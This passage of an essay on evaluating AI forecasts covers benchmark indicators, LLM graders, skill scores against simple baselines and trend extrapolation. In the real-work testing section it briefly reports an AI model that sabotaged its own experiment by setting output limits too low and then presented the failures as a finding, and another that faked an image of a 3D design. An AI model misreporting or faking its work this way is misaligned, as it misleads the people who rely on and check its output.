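| Math | Solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

(The post calls a forecast "falsified" when AI has already done the task, but for a forecast with a probability attached, this simply means that the event happened.)

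If the probabilities were right, about 5 tasks (5 × 0.8 + 5 × 0.2) should be done by the end of the year. By mid-August, three were done or probably done and two were unclear. Cotra concluded that progress was 30–50% faster than expected.

The forecast about the math paper was the hardest to judge. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions, with proofs checked by computer. Several people replied to Cotra that the agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper themselves. Cotra had mainly been thinking of the mathematics and considered the forecast beaten "in spirit". At 20%, the forecast's Brier score is 0.64 if the answer is yes and 0.04 if it is no. The difference of 0.60 is three times the combined score of all five 80% forecasts if they came true. Even when a forecast has an exact probability, its score can still depend on what a single word, such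 as "write", meant.

Cotra also noted that the tasks had been chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI. A list of clearly worded tasks may therefore make AI progress look faster than it is on work that is harder to describe.

### Language models as judges

Grading by hand is slow (Arb's project took about eight weeks), so it would be useful if language models could do it. Cotra had a lot of help from two of them, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol. Their verdicts differed on the birthday party. Fable's was that an AI had probably organized one somewhere without anyone documenting it, but Cotra sided with Sol. Fable's first verdict on the four-minute video was that AI had done it, but when Cotra asked for specific examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. On both tasks, the final verdict in Planned Obsolescence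 was more cautious than Fable's first one.

Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* compared models with Arb's human graders on a newspaper article by Asimov. Arb had found 14 predictions in it. In a representative run, OpenAI's o1 model found 10 of them and gave 7 of those 10 the same score as Arb had. The models were generally harsher than the human graders. They were also inconsistent about what counted as a prediction. Across runs on the same text, o1 extracted between 12 and 17 predictions, and GPT-4o, an earlier model, extracted between 6 and 17.

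This is weak evidence either way. With only ten matched predictions, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted the prompt to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the agreement is higher than it would be on new material. On the other hand, these models are now far behind the best ones. A verdict that matches Arb's can also be wrong, since Arb changed some of its own when readers complained.

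A better test would give current models claims that several people had already judged independently, then compare how much the models differ from the people with how much the people differ from each other. Armstrong's two groups of volunteers differed by 12 points on the same predictions, so a model that differed from either group by that much would be no worse than another group of people. Until someone runs such a test, models are most useful for finding claims and evidence, with a person checking the sources before accepting a verdict.

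## Choosing measurable indicators for a broad claim

Forecasters can avoid many disputes over wording by naming in advance a measurement that will settle the claim. Operationalization means replacing a loosely worded claim with one that people can measure or judge, and it usually changes what the forecast is about. "AI is becoming able to do research" covers choosing a question, running experiments, noticing when a result is wrong, and explaining what it means. "An AI scores 90% on a set of hard math problems" covers much less. An AI might reach that score and still be a poor researcher, or become a good researcher without ever taking the test.

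*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* describes a dilemma for people who write forecasting questions about AI. They can define a concept loosely, so that forecasters answer slightly different questions, or they can put a great deal of work into defining it precisely. The forecaster Misha Yagudin knew of at least five definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Even quantities that look precise can be ambiguous. The amount of computation that a dollar buys depends on the numerical precision, and it is unclear which dollars to count when a chipmaker invests in a startup that spends the money on the chipmaker's chips. The share of labor that AI has automated is also hard to measure, because businesses may change the product instead of automating the old job. For example, a restaurant could design a new menu around what machines cook well.

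### Thresholds that blur at close range

The philosopher Toby Ord defends vague milestones by comparing AI progress to a hike up a mountain whose peak is above the clouds. In the valley, it is useful for the hikers to distinguish being inside the cloud from being above it, because they pack ropes for one and cameras for the other. As they climb, the haze thickens so gradually that they can't tell when they entered the cloud. In this analogy, human-level AI is the cloud and superintelligence is the air above it. Both ideas help people plan from a distance, but neither has a boundary that everyone will recognize on reaching it.

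AI already seems to be at the stage where people disagree about whether it counts as AGI. In February 2026, an article in *Nature* argued that existing AI should count. Ord would set the bar a bit higher but agrees that the matter is debatable. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI was here, as the newsletter Latent Space reported.

Ord forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes civilization. Ord's examples are AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader objected that these milestones differ a lot and that each is vague in its own way. People could argue for years about whether AI "could take over", so such milestones can't settle a dispute about timelines.

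Ord replied that no measurable substitute would serve the same purpose, which is to estimate how long people have to prepare. Forecasting a precise milestone, such as AI that can replace 99% of today's fully remote jobs, requires a second forecast of how the milestone's date relates to the deadline people care about. The answer also depends on the last 1% of jobs, some of which may stay with humans for legal or personal reasons.

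Ord is right about planning, but the reader is right that forecasters can't be compared on a milestone nobody can recognize, because their forecasts can never be scored. A forecaster can meet both needs by estimating the broad claim itself and treating measurements as evidence for or against it.

### How the main indicators work

To find a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has an AI agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the probability that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The curve has the form

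P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The choice of success rate makes a large difference. If k is 1 and the 50% horizon is 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 4 hours and the 99% horizon is just under 10 minutes. Someone who wants to hand over work without checking it should care more about the shorter figures.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, or ECI, combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single scale for comparing models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

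score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Fitting this formula to all the available scores at once yields an estimate of every model's capability, even if the models took different tests. The units are arbitrary, so an ECI of 166 means something only in comparison with other models.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and models without this ability have gained only 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 in September 2024, so the trend implies a score of about 165 in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra came out that month and scored 166, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

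The index is better at showing trends than at ranking models with similar scores. The 90% interval for o1-mini runs from 133 to 138, a range equal to more than four months of progress at the current rate. Scores also change after publication. Lee gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it 166, probably because Epoch re-estimates the scores as new results come in. A forecast about the ECI should therefore state when the judge will check the score.

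A single index number can also hide differences between skills. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on math benchmarks alone, but it scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The software score is more relevant to a forecast about an Automated Coder, and it reverses the overall ranking Lee gives.

Coding uplift is closer to what people want to know about an Automated Coder, but it is hard to measure. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks these figures are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees' estimates in an internal survey in April 2026 had a geometric mean of 4, which may well be too high. Kokotajlo weighed such evidence and settled on 2. If his five-month doubling time for uplift − 1 and his target uplift of 20 stay fixed, starting from 4 instead of 1.04 moves the arrival date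 forward by more than two years.

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Months until an uplift of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's study | 44 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's study | 33 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 |
| 4 | Anthropic's employees | 13 |

The doubling time is also uncertain. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift − 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the latest model was above the long-term trend, and Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. If employees always overstated uplift − 1 by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right, and it would look too short only if the exaggeration had grown.

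Revenue is a less direct sign of ability, because it can also rise when a company devotes more of its computing power to serving customers or earns a larger margin on each one. The AI Futures Project uses the annualized revenue of the leading AI developer, excluding chipmakers such as Nvidia. This revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about 17% per point. The group expects growth to slow from ten times a year to between five and seven times. A further hundredfold increase would take two years at the old rate and almost three at five times a year.

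Some broad claims are about effects on society that have no natural unit. The statistician Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale rates inventions from 1 to 10. A 7 is a leading technology of its decade, such as social media; an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and a 9 is among the most important inventions in history, such as the printing press. A 10 begins a new epoch. The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its expert panel where AI will be on this scale by 2040. Unlike the other indicators, the scale covers AI's effects as a whole, but its ratings are opinions, and judges may not agree on how important an invention is until decades later.

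### Why one group added uplift and revenue

The AI Futures Project's original model relied on time horizon. The forecasters chose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, and the model calculated the "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) needed to reach it. The model then projected when developers would have that much. In August 2026 the group added coding uplift and revenue as alternative ways to estimate the effective compute required.

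The main problem was that no one knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. Suppose one forecaster thinks the required horizon is one month and another thinks it is ten years. At one doubling every seven months, their forecasts differ by log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 doublings, or about four years. Forecasts based on uplift are much less sensitive to the choice of endpoint. The group's full model puts an Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 delays Kokotajlo's date by only three and a half months.

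People also disagree about whether the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially, an assumption that greatly affected the earlier model's dates. The group expects some acceleration of this kind in uplift too, but thinks it will affect the forecast much less. It therefore gives uplift the most weight, although it acknowledges that time horizon is easier to measure.

The change replaces some uncertainty about the endpoint with uncertainty about the starting point. This is probably an improvement, because better experiments could measure today's uplift, but no current experiment can show what horizon an Automated Coder will need.

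Kokotajlo found that all three methods gave nearly the same date and took this as a reason for more confidence. This is a fairly weak reason, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and they all depend on the same projections of effective compute. An error in those projections would move all three dates together. The group acknowledges that it may have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views, although its members mostly avoided looking at the results before choosing.

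### Saturation and other failures

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer measure improvement. FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems from Epoch AI, reached this point in 2026 even at its hardest level, Tier 4. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% early in the year, GPT-5.5 about 75% and Claude Fable 5 88%. By September, GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models explore and solve unfamiliar environments, and 100% on the security test ExploitBench. Sarma and colleagues warn that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

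A benchmark becomes less informative as scores approach 100%. In the ECI formula, the slope of the score with respect to capability is a × score × (1 − score), so a small gain in capability raises the score by less than a tenth as much at 97.6% as at 50%. A forecast that an AI would reach 90% on Tier 4 by 2027 still resolves unambiguously as correct, but the benchmark can't show whether AI is getting better at mathematics beyond that level, let alone at research without an answer key. Time horizons have a similar limit, since METR can't reliably measure a horizon much longer than the longest tasks in its set.

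An indicator can also fail to measure what the forecaster meant. *AI 2027* included a prediction about public attention to AI, which the AI Futures Project graded with a survey. The survey showed no progress, which made this the group's largest error when it compared the scenario's pace with reality. The group still thinks that AI is much more prominent than it was a year earlier, and wonders whether it should have chosen a different measure.

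They may well be right about the survey, but any forecaster whose prediction failed could make the same argument. The fair course is to keep the forecast recorded as a miss and use a better measure for later ones. The group could have protected itself by naming several signs of public attention in advance, such as survey results, news coverage and internet searches.

Models with the same benchmark standing can also differ in how well they do real work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested six models on 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders used the same standards as for human employees, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI. The leaders in October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

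A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI was 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones. GPT-6 Astra, whose launch had led Brockman to say that AGI was here, ran a pilot experiment in which it set the limit on the tested models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

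By November both companies had newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, which were level on the ECI, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. But *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) gives Fable 5.2 an average of 82% on Epoch's work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, a difference that someone who looked only at the index would have missed. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test has 11 tasks, so 17 points is equivalent to fewer than two tasks. The finding that none of the six models met the employee standard is more robust and more relevant to a claim that AI can do research.

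Epoch removed a simple chart-making task from a test of real work because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Removing solved tasks keeps a test useful but lowers the average score, so comparing scores from before and after the change would understate progress.

The tests are also expensive because people still have to grade them. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains why its Remote Labor Index, a test of AI on freelance projects, doesn't leave grading to AI judges. In one case, GPT-5.5 faked an image of a 3D design. A judge could detect this only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry, which requires the same software skills the AI worker lacked. OpenAI's GDPval, another test of professional work, has an automated grader that agrees with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agree with each other.

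### Choosing and weighting indicators in advance

Since every indicator can fail, Sarma and colleagues recommend relying on several imperfect signals. One way is to merge them into an index, as the Center for Security and Emerging Technology did in a report called *Future Indices*. An index captures a fuzzy concept better than any single question, but its average can hide a conflict between indicators. A forecaster can keep the conflict visible by taking four steps before the results are in:

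1. State the broad claim and its date as clearly as possible.
2. Choose a few indicators that are likely to fail for different reasons, including at least one test of real work.
3. For each one, write down the threshold, who will measure it and when, and what will replace it if it saturates.
4. State how likely each indicator is to reach its threshold if the broad claim is true, and how likely if the claim is false.

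The last step is to link the indicator to the claim and give the indicator a weight. If a result is three times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, seeing it should triple the odds on the claim. Here is an invented example for the claim that by the end of 2028, AI can carry out most computer-based research projects as well as a professional researcher.

| Indicator at the end of 2028 | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Odds multiplied by, if reached | Odds multiplied by, if missed |
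|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon of at least one work-month | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Coding uplift of at least 5 | 80% | 25% | 3.2 | 0.27 |
| Graders accept the AI's work on every research task in a real-work test | 70% | 5% | 14 | 0.32 |

Suppose the forecaster starts at 30%, which is odds of 3 to 7, or 0.43. If AI reaches the thresholds for time horizon and uplift, the odds rise to 0.43 × 1.6 × 3.2 ≈ 2.2, or 68%. If it then fails the real-work test, the odds fall to about 0.69, or 41%. If it passes instead, the probability rises to 97%. The real-work test changes the probability so much because an AI that can't do research is very unlikely to pass it, while such an AI could easily have a long time horizon.

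Multiplying this way assumes that the indicators are independent of each other both when the claim is true and when it is false. Time horizon and uplift both depend on coding ability, so the example counts some evidence twice. The forecaster can fix this by treating the two indicators as a pair. If the chance that AI reaches both thresholds is 78% when the claim is true and 22% when it is false, the pair multiplies the odds by about 3.5 instead of 5.1, and the final probability after the failed work test is 32%.

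A judge can also score the forecast for each indicator separately. In the example, the forecaster's overall probability that uplift reaches 5 is 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 25% = 41.5%. The judge can give that number a log score at the end of 2028, even if people still disagree about whether AI can do research.

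## Comparing forecasts with simple baselines

A forecast can score well on an indicator simply because it was easy to make. Anyone can predict that the world will still have more than 5 billion people in ten years. To find out how much a forecaster knew, a judge can compare the forecast with a baseline, a simple forecast that takes almost no knowledge to produce.

### The skill score

The skill score is the share of the baseline's error that the forecast removes:

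skill = 1 − (forecast's error ÷ baseline's error).

A perfect forecast scores 1, one that matches the baseline scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. Suppose a benchmark score stands at 20, a forecaster predicts 50, and it ends at 60. A baseline of no change would be wrong by 40 and the forecaster by 10, so the skill is 1 − 10/40 = 0.75. (Skill compares a forecast's error with the baseline's, just as information gain in bits compares their log scores.) The judge has to say how the error is measured, because squaring the errors in this example would raise the skill to 0.94.

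The no-change baseline is the forecast that the last known value will persist. It is fair for quantities with no long-term trend, such as the price of coal, which has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years. It is too easy to beat on AI benchmarks, because the best score so far can never fall. If the record rises, any forecast of a rise beats the baseline unless it predicts more than twice the actual gain.

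A trend baseline continues the recent rate of change. It is fair when there are several past measurements on a consistent scale, but it requires choosing how far back to look and whether to extend the trend in absolute or percentage terms. If a quantity has just gone from 2 to 4, the baseline predicts 6 next in absolute terms and 8 in percentage terms.

A random baseline gives every possible answer the same probability. The psychologist Philip Tetlock used this "dart-throwing chimp" baseline in forecasting tournaments, as Open Philanthropy describes. If the question is whether a country's borders will expand, shrink or stay the same, the baseline is right a third of the time. It is a fair comparison when the options are fixed in advance and there is no past data to use. Borders rarely move, though, so a baseline that always predicts no change would be harder to beat on that question.

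Muehlhauser found that few long-range forecasting exercises allow a comparison with simple baselines. One substitute is a poll of educated non-specialists on the same questions, but someone has to run it when the forecasts are made.

### The 2025 AI Digest survey

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest asked people to predict what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from November 30 to January 20 and had 421 respondents after filtering. Epoch AI published the results. The respondents were mostly junior and unusually bullish. About 73% said they had some experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

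The skill scores below use the survey's starting values and median forecasts, with no change as the baseline.

| Question | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software issues) | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
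| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath (hard math problems) | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 0.66 |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | −4.6 |

The revenue score uses logarithms because revenue grows by multiplication. The score is 1 − ln(30.4/16) ÷ ln(30.4/4.7) = 0.66, but it would be 0.44 if calculated in plain dollars. The forecasters, who were more bullish about AI than almost anyone, expected about half the actual revenue.

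Public concern barely moved, so a forecast of no change was almost right and the forecast of 2% did very badly by comparison. The skill score is sensitive to the polling period being averaged. Cotra, who took part in the survey and came third, puts the share at 1% for December 2025 alone, which would make the score −0.6. Skill scores have no lower limit and become extreme when the baseline's error is small. A single question brings the average of the seven scores in the table down to almost exactly zero, so the median of 0.73 is a better summary.

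The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so nobody could resolve that question. The average Brier score for the three forecasts is 0.26, marginally worse than a random baseline's 0.25, which gives a skill of −0.03. Against a no-change baseline that gave each increase a 0% probability, the skill is 0.74. Whether the forecasts look worthless or rather good therefore depends on the baseline, and the random one is fairer here because few people in 2024 would have given a higher rating no chance at all.

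Epoch AI concluded from forecasters' written rationales that they underestimated Cybench scores partly because they did not extrapolate existing trends, and partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores. A simple trend baseline might have been more accurate on that question.

Respondents could also give 80% intervals, and just over three quarters of these contained the outcome. This result is much better than in Yaniv and Foster's experiments, though it is based on only seven outcomes. The share was lowest for revenue, at 58%.

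People with short timelines did not do noticeably better or worse than people with long ones. On the benchmarks, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 had a mean score of −0.014, and those who expected it later had +0.059, where higher is better and individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. If the two groups were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 39% of the time. The short-timeline group tended to expect faster benchmark progress, but people can have long timelines without expecting slow benchmark progress. Ege Erdil, who has argued publicly for timelines of several decades, disagrees with Lifland mainly about how much benchmark scores mean.

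*Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three AI Futures Project staff members who made their names public ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. These are good results, but staff could choose whether to be named.

### How the starting point changes the score

OpenAI announced a new reasoning model, o3, in December 2024, while the survey was open. It raised the best SWE-bench Verified score from 55.0% to 71.7% and the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Starting from the later figures leaves the forecasts and outcomes alone but shrinks the baseline's error:

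- SWE-bench Verified, from 55.0%: 1 − 7.1/25.9 = 0.73
- SWE-bench Verified, from 71.7%: 1 − 7.1/9.2 = 0.23
- FrontierMath, from 2%: 1 − 0.7/38.7 = 0.98
- FrontierMath, from 24%: 1 − 0.7/16.7 = 0.96

On SWE-bench Verified, most of the forecast's apparent skill came from the jump that o3 had already made. The FrontierMath forecast still shows skill because it was so close to the actual result.

Neither starting point is right for everybody. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 275 answered after o3, but the survey's organizers took several weeks to update the reference figures, and some later respondents seem to have reasoned from the old 55%. It would be cleaner to score the two groups separately, each from the information available when it answered. The FrontierMath result would then be less impressive, because the median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3 and about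 10% too high among those who answered after. The combined figure was nearly perfect partly because these errors cancelled.

The baseline must also be measured the same way as the outcome. The 24% came from OpenAI's own tests, while Epoch AI's tests, which determined the outcome, gave about 19% for o3.

The survey's starting revenue of $4.7 billion relied on an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, and the true total in December was about $6.4 billion. Correcting only the baseline lowers the skill from 0.66 to 0.59. That seems unfair, because many respondents appear to have multiplied the number they were given by a growth rate, so the low figure would have lowered their forecasts too. The median forecast was 3.4 times the stated starting revenue. The same multiple of $6.4 billion would have been about $21.8 billion, for a skill of 0.79.

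### Testing trend extrapolation on past technologies

A trend baseline needs an error band, because without one readers can't tell whether a miss is unusual. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) worked out how wide the band should be and checked it against the historical costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. To forecast, they take the average yearly change over the last m years and extend it from the latest cost. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, the expected squared error τ years ahead is

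K² × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ comes from future shocks, which nobody could avoid even with perfect knowledge of the trend. The τ²/m comes from having estimated the trend from limited data. A slightly wrong slope does little harm next year and a great deal in twenty years. With K = 0.15, their estimate for solar modules, the formula gives these typical errors (one standard deviation):

| Years ahead | Trend from 5 years of changes | Trend from 33 years of changes |
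|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.2 | factor of 1.2 |
| 5 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 2.3 |

If a forecast is based on five years of data, being wrong by a factor of two would be terrible after one year but ordinary after ten. A judge can therefore compare forecasts made over different periods by dividing each forecast's actual error by its expected error.

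To test this, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts for 53 technologies from every possible past year, using the previous five yearly changes, and compared them with what had happened. This gave 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. This is probably because good years tend to follow good years, and a version of the model that allows for this fitted well. Beyond about 11 years, there was some evidence that progress was slower than the trend implied.

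With that correction, they forecast that solar modules would probably keep getting about 10% cheaper a year, with a 5% chance that the modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

The test somewhat favors trends, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement over the full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which ones those would be. They also studied costs, mostly of chemicals, and AI ability may behave differently. Still, the bands reflect real breaks in trend, because technologies whose improvement suddenly sped up or slowed down stayed in the data as long as they improved overall.

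A more sophisticated trend might not help much. *Moore's law* forecasts project costs from the passage of time, while *Wright's law* forecasts project them from the total amount produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one of them misses badly, the other usually misses in the same direction and by a similar amount.

### A trend baseline for AI

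METR's time horizon is a natural candidate for the same treatment. The calculation here is only illustrative because it uses four models and assumes that the 50% horizon follows a random walk, like the cost of a solar module. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives three of the horizons: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025.

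That is 6.2 doublings in 32 months, or one every 5.2 months, with a typical monthly shock of about 0.2 doublings. Extending the trend 13 months to the end of 2026 gives about 27 hours. The expected error is

0.2 × √(13 + 13²/32) ≈ 0.85 doublings,

or a factor of 1.8, so the band runs from about 15 to 49 hours.

In January 2026 Cotra forecast 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. This is very close to the trend and its band, so even if the forecast proves accurate, it can't show much skill relative to the trend. The same goes for Cotra's forecast of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Planned Obsolescence gives the top score at the time as 154 and recent growth as 15.5 points a year, so another year of growth at that rate would bring the score to 169.5. Both forecasts could look excellent when compared with a baseline of no change.

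The error band also helps a judge interpret surprising results, as long as the judge accounts for measurement error. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, when the illustrative trend implied 6.7. The gap is 0.8 doublings, about two and a half times the expected error for such a short period, but it may not be a break in the trend. METR's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the test had too few tasks hard enough for the new model, as Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) explains, so the true value could have been on the trend. Farmer and Lafond's formula has no term for errors in measuring the latest point, so a judge applying it to time horizons should widen the band.

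The choice of period matters even more. In its January 2026 revision, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over all its data and 130.8 days since 2023. Starting from Opus 4.5, the slower rate gives a time horizon of about 20 hours at the end of 2026, and the faster one about 40. Reasonable people disagreed about which to use. *METR Time Horizons* argued that progress would probably return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). AI Futures Project found that the first models of 2026 had stayed on the faster trend. Either choice favors some forecasts over others, so a judge should publish skill scores against both.

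### Early results for 2026

The AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran a second survey, which closed on January 25, 2026, and added a question about how much AI speeds up work. Its questions cover the whole year, so the forecasts can't get final scores until it ends. Other forecasts of similar quantities already have partial results, and most were too low.

*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In August 2025, Todd predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd blames two mistakes. One was forecasting halfway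 between the older, slower trend and the faster one since 2024. The other was overlooking that, early on, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The o3 problem recurred in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The institute gave the current figure as 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. By Todd's account, AI had already reached 3 hours in April, the month the survey opened, so forecasts that looked like a doubling were close to forecasts of no change.

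Interim results exaggerate how often forecasters were too cautious. When a record can only rise, a forecast can prove too low before its deadline but can't prove too high until the deadline passes. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue, for instance, may still prove too high.

### Forecasts of a break in trend

Trend baselines have a weakness when the forecast is that the trend will break, because they do well until the break and then fail. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), for example, most of the ways for AI research to be fully automated before 2028 involve a fairly large, trend-breaking breakthrough. Steady progress in 2026 would be only weak evidence against such a breakthrough in 2027.

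The objection is a good reason not to grade a forecast that a trend will break by how well it tracks the curve beforehand, but the forecast should still be scored. The forecaster should state in advance the measure, the old trend and the years it covers, the size of the break, a deadline and a probability. The judge then compares that probability with the one the baseline gives to the same event. The baseline's probability isn't zero, because a band built from past errors allows for breaks of the usual size and frequency.

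Suppose the claim is that AI progress over the next year will be at least 1.5 times as fast as before, and that the baseline gives this 10% while the forecaster gives it 40%. If it happens, the forecaster's score relative to the baseline is log₂(0.4/0.1) = 2 bits. If it doesn't, the score is log₂(0.6/0.9) ≈ −0.58 bits, so one correct warning more than offsets three false ones. Over many such forecasts, the forecaster beats the baseline if these accelerations occur more than about 23% of the time.

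A recent case shows why the terms need to be settled first. In November 2026 METR reported that Anthropic's progress since October 2025, on the company's own index of benchmarks, had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Allowing for such problems, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. A forecaster who had set a threshold of 1.5 was therefore probably but not certainly right.

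The answer also depends on which models are counted. METR included models that Anthropic had not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi describes the case against a lasting acceleration, which is that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. Zvi never found this convincing but accepts that it was a valid reading before the internal results appeared. A different measure could give the opposite answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the length of real research tasks AI can handle inside OpenAI grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

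A forecaster should also say whether the break will be a single jump or a lasting change of rate, because the two affect later scores differently. Farmer and Lafond's method starts each forecast from the latest value, so after a jump the baseline is badly wrong once and then starts from the new level. If the rate doubles, the estimate from a baseline that averages the last five years will be only 20% higher after one year and will take all five years to catch up. Someone who predicted the faster rate should keep beating the baseline until then.

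## Measuring how fast reality follows a forecast trajectory

A trajectory forecast can stay useful after its dates have proved wrong, because events may be following the same path at a different speed. The pace multiplier measures that speed:

pace multiplier = speed of real progress ÷ speed the forecast predicted.

A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and a pace of 0.5 means they take twice as long as predicted. *AI 2027* is the best-documented case. Its authors graded it twice and later compared it with new evidence from inside Anthropic.

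### From a scenario to a multiplier

The procedure comes down to five steps:

1. Write a concrete trajectory. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, wrote the period up to mid-2025 first, then the next period, and so on to the end. They then scrapped the draft and did it all again.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly on the path or heading somewhere else.
4. If they are roughly on it, estimate how fast they are moving compared with the scenario.
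5. Move the remaining dates to match.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure is an average over categories of prediction, which ranged from 58% to 66% depending on the kind of average. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

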